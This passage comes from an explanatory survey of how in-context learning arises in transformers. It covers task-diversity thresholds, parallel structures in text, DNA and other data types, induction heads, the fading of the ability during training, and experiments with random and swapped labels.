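*ŵ* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + *σ*²*I*)⁻¹ *X*ᵀ*y*

For example, suppose that training included only lines of slope 1 and slope 3, and that the prompt contains many points from a line of slope 2.5. The first method settles on 3, the closest slope on its list, while ridge regression settles on about 2.5.

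With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first method and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues located a threshold by training the transformer on more sequences from the same set of tasks. With fewer than 16,384 tasks (2¹⁴), the extra training made it more specialised and didn't help with new tasks. With 32,768 (2¹⁵) or more, the extra training brought it closer to ridge regression and improved its results on new tasks, even though the set of training tasks was still finite.

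A predictor that knows the list of training tasks has the lowest possible loss on them. Above the threshold, the transformer did not reach this minimum, and for that reason it could handle new tasks. The assumption that training reaches the minimum was the weakest step in the Bayesian argument. Too little training does not seem to explain the failure, since the threshold stayed where it was when the researchers trained some smaller networks four times as long. They suggest that something in training favours simpler solutions. In line with this, the threshold fell when they added weight decay, a penalty on large weights, though overall performance got worse. The threshold was also lower for a smaller transformer, at between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

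"Non-Bayesian" in the paper's title means only that the network did not use the list of training tasks as its prior. Ridge regression is the Bayesian method when the prior is the whole distribution of *w*, so the network behaved as if it had learned the distribution its training tasks were drawn from.

The test tasks were new, but they came from the same distribution as the training tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) tested transformers on tasks outside that distribution. It varied the number of training tasks and the range of directions they covered, measured as an angle. Transformers trained on a narrow range could learn new tasks within it but still fail on tasks in nearly the opposite direction, at 175 degrees. They succeeded on those tasks once the training angle reached about 120 degrees, and adding layers did not change that threshold.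 A network trained on thousands of similar tasks can therefore end up able to learn only new tasks of the same kind.

Nobody knows how to apply either measure to web text. Raventós and colleagues note that it isn't clear how to divide a large body of text into tasks, so researchers cannot say how far GPT-3's training was above or below a threshold.

### Removing parallel phrases from real text

Lampinen and colleagues had suggested that parallel sentences in ordinary prose might teach a model to use examples. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested a similar idea on real text in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*. They defined a parallel structure as two phrases in the same context window that follow a similar template. For example, an article might name a basketball player and his position, then do the same for a teammate some paragraphs later.

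To find pairs of parallel phrases automatically, the researchers trained a small GPT-2 model for one step on the earlier phrases. If this raised the probability the model gave to the last token of a later phrase, they counted the phrases as parallel and used the size of the increase to measure the strength of the link. The phrases in a pair were 343 tokens apart on average. The researchers then replaced the last token of each later phrase with a random one, which broke the pattern, and continued training GPT-2 models of four sizes on the altered text. For comparison, they trained other copies on intact text and on text in which they had replaced the same number of tokens at random positions.

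The nine test tasks included changing verb tenses and copying words, and each prompt contained 64 to 128 examples. Breaking the parallel structures cut accuracy's margin over guessing by an average of 51 per cent, while random damage cut it by about 2 per cent. The margin fell from 34.8 to 16.7 percentage points in the model with 345 million weights, and from 38.7 to 24.0 in the largest, which had 1.6 billion.

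After fine-tuning on 128 examples, models trained on text without parallel structures did the tasks about as well as models trained on randomly damaged text (62.4 against 62.1 per cent for the largest), so what the former had mainly lost was the ability to pick up the task from a prompt.

Exact repetition explained only part of the effect. When Chen and colleagues left repeated phrases intact and broke only the other parallels, accuracy still fell by 38 per cent. The score on copying words fell by 82 per cent, although the text still contained plenty of repetition. Breaking other long-distance links between words lowered accuracy by only 17.5 per cent.

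This is the most direct evidence that the structure of ordinary text matters, but it doesn't quite test where the ability comes from. The models could already learn in context before the experiment began, because training new ones from scratch would have cost too much. Besides lacking parallels, the damaged text repeatedly set up a pattern and then broke it, which penalises a model for predicting that patterns will continue. Chen and colleagues chose this method to make the models unlearn the ability. A model that had never seen parallel phrases might be better at using examples than one trained on patterns that break.

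### DNA, proteins and chess

If in-context learning depends on general features of data, such as clustering and parallels, it shouldn't require human language, but in 2023 it seemed doubtful that models could do it with DNA. *HyenaDNA* (2023), which introduced a model of DNA sequences, described in-context learning without further training as challenging because DNA has a tiny vocabulary and nothing like labeled examples. Its developers added a brief tuning phase to teach the model the idea of classification.

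In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested Evo2, a much larger model, without any tuning. Evo2 had learned to predict the next nucleotide, one of the four letters of DNA, from up to 9.3 trillion tokens. They wrote 100 rules that turn one string of eight bits into another, for example by reversing it or flipping every bit, and encoded the bits as nucleotides. With A for 1 and C for 0, 10110101 becomes ACAACACA, and flipping the bits gives CACCACAC. Each prompt contained up to 128 input-output pairs that followed one rule, then a new input. For comparison, they gave the same puzzles to Qwen3, a family of language models, with random digits in place of letters.

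Accuracy rose with the number of examples for both Evo2 and Qwen3. At 128 examples, the Evo2 models with 7 billion and 40 billion weights got more than 40 per cent right, and the largest Qwen3 model got nearly 35 per cent. Both beat a method that always gave the most frequent output in the prompt. The comparison is weak evidence about which learns better, because Qwen3 copied the input correctly in only one of eight trials but copies without difficulty when the prompt separates examples with arrows and line breaks. The Evo2 results do show that a model can learn rules from examples without having been trained on human language.

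In *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities*, Breslow, Han and colleagues (2026) extended the test to more kinds of data and added a stricter control. They shuffled the outputs in the prompt, so that the model saw the same inputs and outputs in the wrong pairs. A model that only imitates typical outputs should do as well with the shuffled prompt as with the original.

| Data | Examples in prompt | Correct pairs (%) | Shuffled pairs (%) |
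|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 64 | 30.0 | 16.1 |
| DNA | 64 | 33.2 | 15.2 |
| Integer sequences | 64 | 48.1 | 16.7 |
| Images | 31 | 43.5 | 18.3 |
| Time series | 48 | 32.6 | 14.0 |
| Proteins | 48 | 26.4 | 16.5 |

The correct pairs helped in all six. The gaps may be larger than the benefit of the examples alone, because when a rule has only two possible outputs, shuffling can teach the opposite rule. The training data for the integer and time-series models is also less clearly unarranged. The integer model learned from an encyclopaedia of number sequences, many of which resemble rule-finding puzzles, and the time-series data included synthetic series.

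A model trained on chess games showed no benefit from correct pairs, and one trained on piano music gained about one percentage point. So not every kind of richly structured data leads to in-context learning that this test can detect. But both models were small, with about 50 million weights, and the chess prompts had to express bits as knight moves and had room for only eight examples. Breslow and colleagues say that a failure may mean only that nobody has found the right prompt.

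### What attention contributes

Chan and colleagues also trained recurrent networks, including LSTMs, of similar size to the transformer and on the same data. They tried 15 combinations of settings for each of four recurrent designs, and none did better than chance at in-context learning. The transformers were at least as good at remembering labels, so a stronger tendency to memorise doesn't explain the recurrent networks' failure.

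Yet recurrent networks had succeeded in other experiments. Wang and colleagues' network learned to play bandits, and in Xie and colleagues' artificial text the LSTM beat the transformer. Memorised answers would not have worked in the bandit problems, but Chan and colleagues' networks could lower their loss by memorising. To learn from context instead, they had to compare a query with eight earlier images. Attention makes those comparisons directly, whereas a recurrent network has to store all eight images and their labels because the query that determines which one matters comes last. This is a plausible explanation for the different results, but Chan and colleagues left the question open.

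In *In-Context Language Learning*, Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared a wider range of designs, including convolutional networks, which combine nearby tokens through fixed filters, and newer recurrent designs called state-space models. They generated artificial languages from small random machines, each of which moves between a few states and emits a symbol at every step. Each prompt contained strings from one machine not used in training, and the network had to continue in the same language. According to the paper, researchers have observed some in-context learning in all these kinds of network, given suitable training. But transformers did much better than the others on the artificial languages, including designs that had matched them on simpler tasks.

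The researchers traced the advantage to attention heads that find earlier occurrences of the last few symbols and tally what came next. Building such heads by hand into recurrent and convolutional networks improved them too. The heads also helped models with 340 million weights predict ordinary text, reducing perplexity (a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token) by up to 6.7 per cent.

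The details of attention also matter. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, studied regression problems like those of Raventós and colleagues, but made neighbouring examples resemble each other, as neighbouring passages of text do. If the query is unrelated to the examples, *ℓ* similar examples are worth only as much as

*ℓ*(effective) = *ℓ* (1 + *ρ*) / (*k* + *ρ*)

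independent ones, where *ρ* is the noise and *k* measures how similar the examples are, starting from 1 for independent examples. With *ρ* = 0.25 and *k* = 3, a hundred examples count as about 38. But if the query also resembles the examples near it, the error falls. Standard attention benefited from this much more than linear attention, a simplified version without the softmax, presumably because it can give most of its weight to the few examples closest to the query. Natural text clusters in both ways, so it may suit the standard transformer particularly well.

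Attention isn't strictly necessary for in-context learning. *In-context learning emerges in chemical reaction networks without attention* (Floyd, Lopez Rios and colleagues, 2026) shows in theory and in simulation that a system of chemical reactions can infer a rule from examples. Instead of comparing items in pairs, the system maps the entire input onto several subspaces at once, and the largest projection determines the output. The paper offers this as a blueprint for adaptive chemical systems, so it shows that such a system can learn in context, not that it would acquire the ability from ordinary data. Evo2 doesn't show that attention is unnecessary either, because it mixes convolutional layers with attention. The evidence so far suggests that attention makes in-context learning much easier to acquire, especially from data that also reward memorising.

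### An unintended meta-training set?

Chan and colleagues arranged their training data, although they did not reshuffle labels. They chose how many sequences would be bursty and placed three copies of the query's character in each bursty sequence. If "unplanned" means "not arranged in the data", their networks' in-context learning was planned. So was that of Raventós and colleagues' transformers, which were trained only on regression problems.

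Language is naturally bursty. For example, the name of a minor politician may appear on very few of the pages in a training set, but a dozen times on one of them. A model is unlikely to have stored much about her, so it must rely on the earlier text on that page. Chan and colleagues compare such stretches of text to meta-training sequences. Writers repeat the name because they are still writing about her, and the repetition gives the model practice at learning from context.

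Web text is in this sense an unintended meta-training set, though a diluted one whose tasks have no clear boundaries. Its structure could also become intentional. Chan and colleagues proposed that researchers use their findings to design datasets for other fields, and a developer who selects text for its burstiness or parallel phrases, or adds more tasks, is shaping the data on purpose.

DNA gives the clearest case of in-context learning that nobody arranged. Evo2 learned from genomes, which no person wrote, and it was trained only to predict nucleotides. Remarks in *HyenaDNA* suggest that at least some specialists did not expect such a model to learn from examples without tuning, although these specialists did not build Evo2. Smaller Evo2 models also had the ability. The model with 1 billion weights already improved steadily with more examples, and the one with 40 billion did hardly better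 than the one with 7 billion.

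## How the ability forms and fades during training

In some of Chan and colleagues' runs, in-context learning faded as training continued. Testing only the finished model can't reveal this, so researchers test checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at intervals during training. They have found that in-context learning can appear in transformers within a short stretch of training, and that it later disappears in some small transformers.

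### An induction head at work

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. In the text A B C A, where each letter stands for a token, B followed A the first time, so B is a reasonable guess for the next token. A transformer can make this guess with two attention heads in different layers.

At each position, the first-layer head attends to the position just before it and adds the identity of that token to the activations:

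| Position | Token | What the first-layer head adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing |
| 2 | B | the previous token was A |
| 3 | C | the previous token was B |
| 4 | A | the previous token was C |

The second-layer head takes these enriched activations as input. At position 4, its query represents the current token, A, while the key at each position represents the previous token. The query matches the key at position 2, so the head attends mostly to that position. The value there represents B, and the head raises the probability that B comes next. Strictly speaking, only this second head is the induction head.

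The weights encode the comparison rather than particular tokens, so the circuit can also complete pairs that never occurred in training. Olsson and colleagues used this to identify induction heads. They gave models repeated strings of random tokens and looked for heads that attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence and copied it.

Translating a word or labelling a new example takes more than copying. A head that matched similar items as well as identical ones could do something close to few-shot learning, and Olsson and colleagues found a few such heads in a model with 13 billion weights. One copied random strings and, when a sentence appeared in English, French and German, also attended to the word in the earlier versions that corresponded to the next word. Another worked on lists in which a number marked each kind of pair, such as 0 for a month and an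 animal and 3 for a colour and a fruit. About 65 per cent of its attention went to earlier lines of the same kind as the current one. Olsson and colleagues selected these examples, so they show what induction heads can do but not how much of in-context learning they account for.

### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues tracked in-context learning through training using their measure, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with two or more layers, the gap was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) until the model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. It reached about 0.4 nats by 5 billion tokens and stayed there for the rest of training. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the right token about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. For the large models, this rise came 1 or 2 per cent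 of the way through training.

Induction heads formed in the same window. The overall loss also fell faster for a while, leaving a visible bump in an otherwise smooth curve. Individual predictions changed as one would expect if induction heads were responsible. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models became better at completing the name "Dursleys" after it had appeared, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

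Models with only one layer never formed induction heads and gained little from context. Olsson and colleagues used this for an experiment. They altered the architecture so that the key at position *j* could include some of the key from the position before:

*k*ⱼ ← *s* *k*ⱼ + (1 − *s*) *k*ⱼ₋₁

Training sets *s*, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head. A head with a low *s* can match the previous token without relying on an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. This is better evidence than the coincidence in timing, because the researchers made induction heads easier to form and in-context learning changed too.

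The circuit's two parts help explain why it forms so suddenly. The second head has nothing to match until the first one records previous tokens, and those records are of little use until the second head reads them. In a simplified model where the two parts have strengths *a* and *b* and the loss is (1 − *ab*)², gradient descent raises *a* at a rate proportional to 2*b*(1 − *ab*). This expression is about 0.02 when both strengths are 0.01, and 0.75 when both are 0.5. Learning is therefore very slow at first and speeds up as each part makes the other more useful.

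In 2023, Gautam Reddy studied this kind of abrupt learning in a task of classifying items from examples. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) derives the sudden formation of an induction head from the training dynamics of a simplified transformer. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) finds that, in a minimal task, the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the context length.

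In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested checkpoints of Pythia, a family of language models of many sizes trained on real text, and found that performance on complex tasks improved gradually with training. Performance on easier pattern-matching tasks seemed to jump, but they warn that the checkpoints may have been too far apart to show a gradual rise. A sudden improvement in copying therefore need not mean that the rest of few-shot learning appears at the same time.

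### From small models to large ones

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size, but their evidence was much stronger for small models. When they removed individual heads from small models made only of attention layers, almost all the in-context learning disappeared with the induction heads. Most transformers also contain feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. In small models with both kinds of layer, removing induction heads still reduced in-context learning, but the researchers could not be sure how much of the remainder came from interactions between the two.

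Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their largest models. For some of these models, they had only about 15 checkpoints, which makes the coincidence in timing weaker evidence. It is also possible that early in training, a model learns to combine attention heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful circuits together. Induction heads would then form just as in-context learning improves without being the main cause of the improvement. Olsson and colleagues called their overall case circumstantial.

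*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of removing induction heads from somewhat larger language models. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance at predicting artificial sequences, while a model with 3 billion weights did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads did little harm. Models of this size therefore depend on induction heads for this task, though one would expect these heads to matter most on repeated artificial sequences.

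Niu and colleagues found that the Pythia models could continue patterns of random tokens, which they can't have memorised, but did worse when the tokens were rare. A fully general copying rule would work equally well for any tokens, so the models' copying seems to be only partly general. Niu and colleagues also cite work by Yin and Steinhardt on a different type of head, which builds an internal representation of the task. According to that work, these heads develop from induction heads as training continues and contribute more to few-shot learning than induction heads do.

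The loss-based measure also fits poorly with GPT-3's results. Olsson and colleagues found a gap of about 0.4 nats across many model sizes, whereas GPT-3's few-shot scores rose steeply with size. This may be partly because larger models already predict the 50th token better, which makes further reduction harder. A constant gap does not imply that a model's ability to learn a task from examples has stopped changing.

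### An ability that disappears

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, repeated the handwritten-character experiments. They trained most of their networks for 50 million steps, whereas Chan's group had stopped after about 500,000 in the setting that most favoured in-context learning. The context always included the query's character and its label, so copying that label was enough to answer every training question.

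In-context learning appeared, peaked and then slowly faded. Meanwhile, the network got better at recalling labels from its weights. The training loss kept falling throughout, so it gave no sign that in-context learning was fading.

This replacement of copying, called transience, can happen even when copying already gives the right answer every time, because the loss can still fall. A network that gives the right label a probability of 0.99 has a loss of about 0.01, while one that gives it 0.999 has a loss of about 0.001, so gradient descent keeps moving the network towards the second. Singh and colleagues suggest that copying from context has a small lasting disadvantage because softmax always gives some attention to the wrong examples, so the match is never perfect. A label stored in the weights does not depend on finding a match. They did not test this hypothesis.

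Several changes to the network and data affected how quickly the ability faded:

- Adding layers made no consistent difference, but wider networks, with more numbers per token, lost the ability more slowly.
- With more characters, in-context learning reached a higher peak and declined more gradually.
- When characters followed Zipf's law with an exponent of 1, the peak came much later. With an exponent of 2, in-context learning never appeared.
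- When the researchers replaced the images with token representations from a language model, the ability faded sooner.

The most effective remedy was a penalty on large weights, which stopped in-context learning from declining for as long as the researchers trained the networks. However, these networks memorised few labels or none. The penalty helped when applied to the feed-forward layers but not when applied only to the attention layers. Other research has found that feed-forward layers store much of what a network memorises, so this result suggests that memorised labels were displacing in-context learning.

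### Two strategies that share a layer

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) investigated why in-context learning appears at all if training ends up favouring another strategy. They used a transformer with only two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. Each training sequence held two characters with their labels, then a query that showed one of those characters again, usually in a different drawing. The 12,800 characters kept the same labels throughout training.

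The researchers used four tests to determine which strategy the network was using:

| Test | What the context contains | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| In-context | the query's character, with the usual labels replaced by 0 and 1 | the network copies the label from the matching example |
| In-weights | neither the query's character nor its label | the network recalls the label without help |
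| Mixed | the right label, but next to a different character | the network recalls which of the available labels is right |
| Flip | the query's character and another, with their usual labels swapped | the network relies on the examples more than on its memory |

In-context learning rose and fell as before, but the strategy that replaced it still relied partly on context. The network used the context to narrow the choice to two labels and its weights to pick one of them, which Singh and colleagues call context-constrained in-weights learning. On the mixed test, it chose correctly between the two available labels 98.7 per cent of the time. Pure recall remained poor even after a very long run, with only 0.08 per cent correct on the in-weights test, compared with about 0.008 per cent for guessing.

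The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences. During that time, the network's answers on the flip test shifted from the labels in the examples to the labels it had learned in training.

To locate the change inside the network, the researchers combined layers from different checkpoints. Giving each checkpoint the second layer from the end of training left its behaviour much the same, except at the very start of the run. When they fixed the first layer at its state at one point in training, later changes to the second layer made almost no difference. The change of strategy therefore took place in the first layer. Its heads had attended to the previous token, as an induction circuit requires, but later each label's position attended to itself, so the activations at a label no longer carried information about the character beside it. The second-layer heads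 still attended to a label and copied it, but now they selected the label paired with the query during training.

Sharing a layer also helped in-context learning appear. When Singh and colleagues reshuffled the labels in every sequence, so that only in-context learning could work, the network learned very slowly. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer from a network that had finished training on fixed labels. In this small network, an alternative to in-context learning had helped build part of the circuit that in-context learning needed. This is surprising because meta-training reshuffles labels to rule out such alternatives.

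But that second layer came from a network that had once learned in context, which might have shaped the layer. The researchers therefore trained another network only on the mixed task, where copying from a matching example is impossible. Its second layer could still support in-context learning, but only if they took it after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences. When they took the whole network after it had mastered the mixed strategy and trained it on the original data, in-context learning did not appear, so it had to develop before the mixed strategy was complete.

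Singh and colleagues summarised these effects in a small mathematical model. Let *E*(context) be the error of the in-context strategy and *E*(mixed) the error of the other. The loss is

*L* = ( *E*(context) + *μ* ) × *E*(mixed) + *α* ‖*a*‖² ‖*d*‖²

Here *a* and *d* are lists of numbers that represent the two strategies' versions of the first layer. Both errors also depend on two other lists, which the strategies share. The last term represents competition by penalising having both *a* and *d* at once. The list *d* is longer than *a* and takes longer to learn, so in-context learning develops first. If *μ* is above zero, some loss remains even when *E*(context) reaches zero, and gradient descent can remove it only by improving the mixed strategy. As *d* grows, the competition term then pushes *a* back towards zero. If *μ* is zero, in-context learning has no lasting disadvantage and remains.

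This suggested a way to make in-context learning last. In the original data, the context usually showed a different drawing of the query's character, so the in-context strategy had to match two images that varied, while the mixed strategy matched an image to a fixed label. When the researchers made the drawing in the context identical to the query, in-context learning persisted. It also showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer network when they made the same change to the data.

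### When there is too much to memorise

More varied data can also preserve in-context learning. Gibson and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Before training, they drew *K* ten-state chains, then generated each training sequence from one of them. A network can predict the next state by counting how often each state has followed the current one so far, which works for any chain. It can also identify which of the *K* chains produced the sequence and apply that chain's stored probabilities. This method needs less context but fails on new chains.

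The outcome depended on two thresholds. With few chains, the network never learned the general counting method and came to rely on stored chains. Above the first threshold, *K*₁, an induction head formed abruptly and the network could predict new chains. If *K* was still below a second threshold, *K*₂, this ability later gave way to stored chains. The time it lasted grew roughly as

duration ∝ 1 / (*K*₂ − *K*)²

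Halving the distance to the second threshold, *K*₂, therefore made the general method last about four times as long. Gibson and colleagues propose that above *K*₂ it lasts indefinitely, because the network can't reliably store and retrieve so many chains. No finite training run can confirm this, but Raventós and colleagues found a similar threshold in their regression experiments.

Gibson and colleagues treat transience as a form of overfitting, in which the network keeps improving on the training chains but gets worse on others. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) calls it an underfitting phenomenon. According to its theory, training always moves towards the memorising solution, and a rough approximation to that solution happens to resemble the general one. For example, a network that had learned only the average and spread of its training tasks could not yet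 tell them apart, so it would treat a new task much like an old one.

One of the two labels describes the network before the change and the other describes it afterwards, so they conflict less than they seem to. The papers mainly disagree about what the network learns. Gibson and colleagues traced separate circuits for the general and memorising methods, whereas the other paper describes a single solution at different degrees of completion and extends this account to transformers.

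Two other theories concern which strategy a model ends up using. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) explains the choice as a tradeoff between how well a strategy fits the data and how complex it is, so a memorising strategy has to fit well enough to offset the complexity of everything it stores. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) show in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* that chance also matters, because the random starting weights of their simplified transformers determined which of several in-context circuits formed.

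### Does this happen in language models?

Nobody appears to have shown that few-shot learning emerges and then disappears during the training of a full-scale language model. Singh and colleagues wrote in 2023 that this had not been documented and that they lacked the resources to test it. All the clear cases come from small networks trained on artificial tasks.

The closest evidence from real text concerns a rule of grammar. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained a model with 11.5 million weights on web pages and gave it openings such as "Sue cried because". The correct pronoun is "she", but "he" is more common in the training text. After 925 steps, the model chose "she" in 94 per cent of such cases. By step 3,500 it almost never did, although the training text still contained examples of the rule and the loss curve did not show the change. It still chose "he" correctly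 after "Tom cried because", so it could still complete sentences of this form.

The rule survived in every run on a collection of children's stories, where "she" often follows a girl's name. In public checkpoints of Pythia, it appeared early in models of every size and later collapsed in the smallest, but not in those with 410 million weights or more. Li and Sreedhar describe this as losing a rule stored in the weights. Applying the rule is not few-shot learning, but it counts as in-context learning in the broad sense because the model uses an earlier word to choose a later one. Their result shows that training on ordinary text can remove such an ability from a small model while the loss continues to fall.

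Few-shot learning may be less likely to fade in large models, for three reasons. Web text has too many rare names and topics for a model to rely on memory alone. A name repeated on a page usually consists of the same tokens each time, much like the identical drawings that made in-context learning last. Developers also commonly penalize large weights. The ability could still partly fade, especially in small models that developers train for a very long time to make them cheap to run.

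Training preserves in-context learning only while it remains a good way to lower the loss. With coins of unknown bias, no stored answer can replace it, so removing it would not lower the loss. With Singh and colleagues' fixed labels, another strategy achieved a slightly lower loss, and the objective did not penalize losing the ability. Developers who want to keep few-shot learning have to test for it separately during training, and many do. If they choose a checkpoint or training setting because it scores well on those tests, they are selecting for in-context learning, even though the loss function has no term for it.

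## Does the model learn the task or recognise it?

A developer who tests few-shot learning during training measures two abilities at once. Task recognition means using the examples to identify a task the model already knows. Task learning means acquiring from the examples an input-output rule that the model did not know. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, expressed the difference as an equation. A model that only recognises tasks takes in the inputs and the labels in the prompt, but makes no use of which label belongs to which input:

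*p*(answer | query, input-label pairs) = *p*(answer | query, inputs, labels)

A model that only recognises the task can tell from two film reviews, labelled "positive" and "negative", that it should judge opinions of films. It would judge the next review the same way even if the two labels were swapped.

### Four versions of one prompt

The equation suggests an experiment in which researchers tamper with the labels and leave the rest of the prompt alone. Take this prompt:

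```
A dull, lifeless film -> negative
A joy from start to finish -> positive
Funny and touching ->
```

The last review is favourable, so the usual answer is "positive". The table shows what two idealised models would answer as the labels in the examples change.

| Labels in the examples | A model that only recognises the task | A model that relies only on the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | positive |
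| Random | positive | a guess |
| Swapped | positive | negative |
| "foo" for negative, "bar" for positive | a guess | bar |

Real models may do some of each, so their scores can fall anywhere between the two columns.

### Random labels

The dispute began when *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) reported that replacing the correct labels in a prompt's examples with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points. The study tested six language models, including GPT-3, with between 774 million and 175 billion weights. It used up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, covering subjects such as sentiment, hate speech and paraphrase, with 16 examples in each prompt. Random labels lowered scores by an average of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and the models still did better than with no examples.

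Other changes to the prompt did more damage. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered the performance of several models by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to choose a label directly. When the prompt listed only inputs or only labels, which removed the paired format, the examples helped little or not at all. The models evidently used the examples to identify what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and how to set them out, but supplied the connection between input and answer themselves.

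Min and colleagues concluded that whether language models learn new tasks from a prompt depends on what "learn" means. Their results suggest that models do not if learning means picking up the input-label connection from the examples, but that they do if it also includes adapting to the texts, labels and format. They added that in-context learning might fail on any task whose input-label connection the model had not already picked up in training.

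Some effects were much larger than the average. On a set of financial news sentences, random labels lowered the score of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, by nearly 14 points. Random labels also give a model no alternative rule to learn, since in a task with two labels about half of them are right by chance. Even a model that could learn a new rule would do best to rely on what it already knew. The experiment therefore shows that the models could manage without correct pairs of inputs and labels, but it doesn't show whether they could use them.

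### Meaningless labels and swapped ones

Pan and colleagues tested this with labels that carry no meaning. They used 16 classification datasets and three families of models, GPT-3, Meta's LLaMA and OPT, from 350 million to 175 billion weights. In one condition the labels were random. In another, numbers, letters or symbols replaced the usual words, and the prompt contained no description of the task. The models tended to associate "0" with negative reviews, so the researchers randomly reassigned the symbols to classes for every prompt.

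With random labels, even the smallest models scored above chance, and larger models scored about the same. The GPT-3 model with 350 million weights beat guessing by around 10 points with only eight examples. With meaningless labels, small models did poorly however many examples they had, while large ones improved steeply with more examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with meaningless labels as with ordinary ones. The largest LLaMA model also improved, but still did worse with meaningless labels than with ordinary ones. Sentiment was easier to learn from meaningless labels than judging whether one sentence follows from another, a task on which GPT-3 had also done poorly with ordinary labels.

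Swapped labels are a harsher test, because the examples contradict what the model learned in training. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 examples per class and swapped the two labels in an increasing share of them. They scored answers against the correct labels, so a model that followed the swapped examples would score below 50 per cent. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 per cent with correct labels to 22.5 per cent with all of them swapped. It would have scored 9.7 per cent if it had reversed every answer. The largest PaLM models also fell well below half, to as little as 31 per cent, whereas small models hardly changed their answers. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about 50 per cent, so the swapped examples made them less accurate but didn't lead them to consistently give the swapped labels.

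When Jerry Wei and colleagues used "foo" and "bar" as labels, model size again made a large difference on some tasks. On a dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM stayed near chance with 8 or 62 billion weights but scored well above it with 540 billion. On other tasks, such as sentiment, even small models did better than chance.

"Larger language models do in-context learning differently" describes the ability to override familiar labels as emerging with scale, but some of its comparisons don't isolate the effect of size. It classes even the GPT-3 model with 175 billion weights as "small" because that model behaved like the small ones, which makes the result partly true by definition. OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002, which also differed from GPT-3 in its training. The PaLM models are better evidence because they shared their training data and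 differed only in size.

Instruction tuning, which is further training on many tasks phrased as instructions, also affects how models use labels. Flan-PaLM is the instruction-tuned version of PaLM. When the labels were "foo" and "bar", the smallest Flan-PaLM beat the smallest PaLM by 9.6 points. When the usual labels were swapped, no Flan-PaLM model scored below chance, as a model that followed the swap would have. Instruction tuning had made the models better at learning arbitrary labels but more reliant on the usual meaning of familiar ones.

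### Why the results seem to conflict

The Bayesian account of in-context learning can accommodate all these results. Suppose that a model weighs two readings of the labels, the usual one and the swapped one. After *n* swapped examples, the odds are

odds(swapped : usual) = prior odds × *r*^*n*

where *r* is how much one example favours the swapped reading, as far as the model can tell. To take invented numbers, suppose training has left the odds at 10,000 to 1 against the swapped reading. A large model that gets a factor of 3 from each example changes its mind after nine of them, since 3⁹ is 19,683. A small model that gets a factor of only 1.2 needs 51, more than the prompts in these experiments contained.

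With "foo" and "bar", the odds start even. One example shifts them in either model, though only slightly in the small one. With random labels, roughly equal numbers of examples favour each reading, so the odds stay near 10,000 to 1 and neither model's answers change. So a single method of weighing evidence could look like recognition in one experiment and like learning in another.

The calculation also fits the behaviour of GPT-3's largest model, which learned arbitrary symbols in one study but could not fully follow swapped labels in another. It fits the findings on the number of examples too. Min and colleagues found little improvement beyond eight examples, but most of their tests used models with 13 billion weights or fewer. Pan and colleagues found that the benefit of correct labels over random ones grew with both model size and the number of examples.

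If a model only recognised the task, swapping the labels in its examples would not hurt its performance. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with swapped labels on tasks they could do with correct ones. This drop shows that the models use the example pairs, even if they don't reverse their answers.

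Recognition and learning may also interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked both abilities through the training of language models. The two competed, and few-shot performance was worse when they competed more strongly. By combining models adaptively, the researchers made two small ones outperform a model with more than twice as many weights. The competition between recognition and learning resembles the one between copying and memory that Singh's group found in small networks, though the abilities are not the same.

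The models in these label experiments all date from 2023 or earlier, so their percentages are a poor guide to the systems of 2026. Larger models should follow the pairs more closely, but instruction tuning may make them keep to the usual meanings of familiar words. Long context windows should favour learning over recognition because they fit more examples. By the arithmetic above, even if each example shifted the odds by a factor of only 1.01, about 930 examples would overcome odds of 10,000 to 1, provided that the model kept adding up the evidence over that many examples.

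### Several tasks in one prompt

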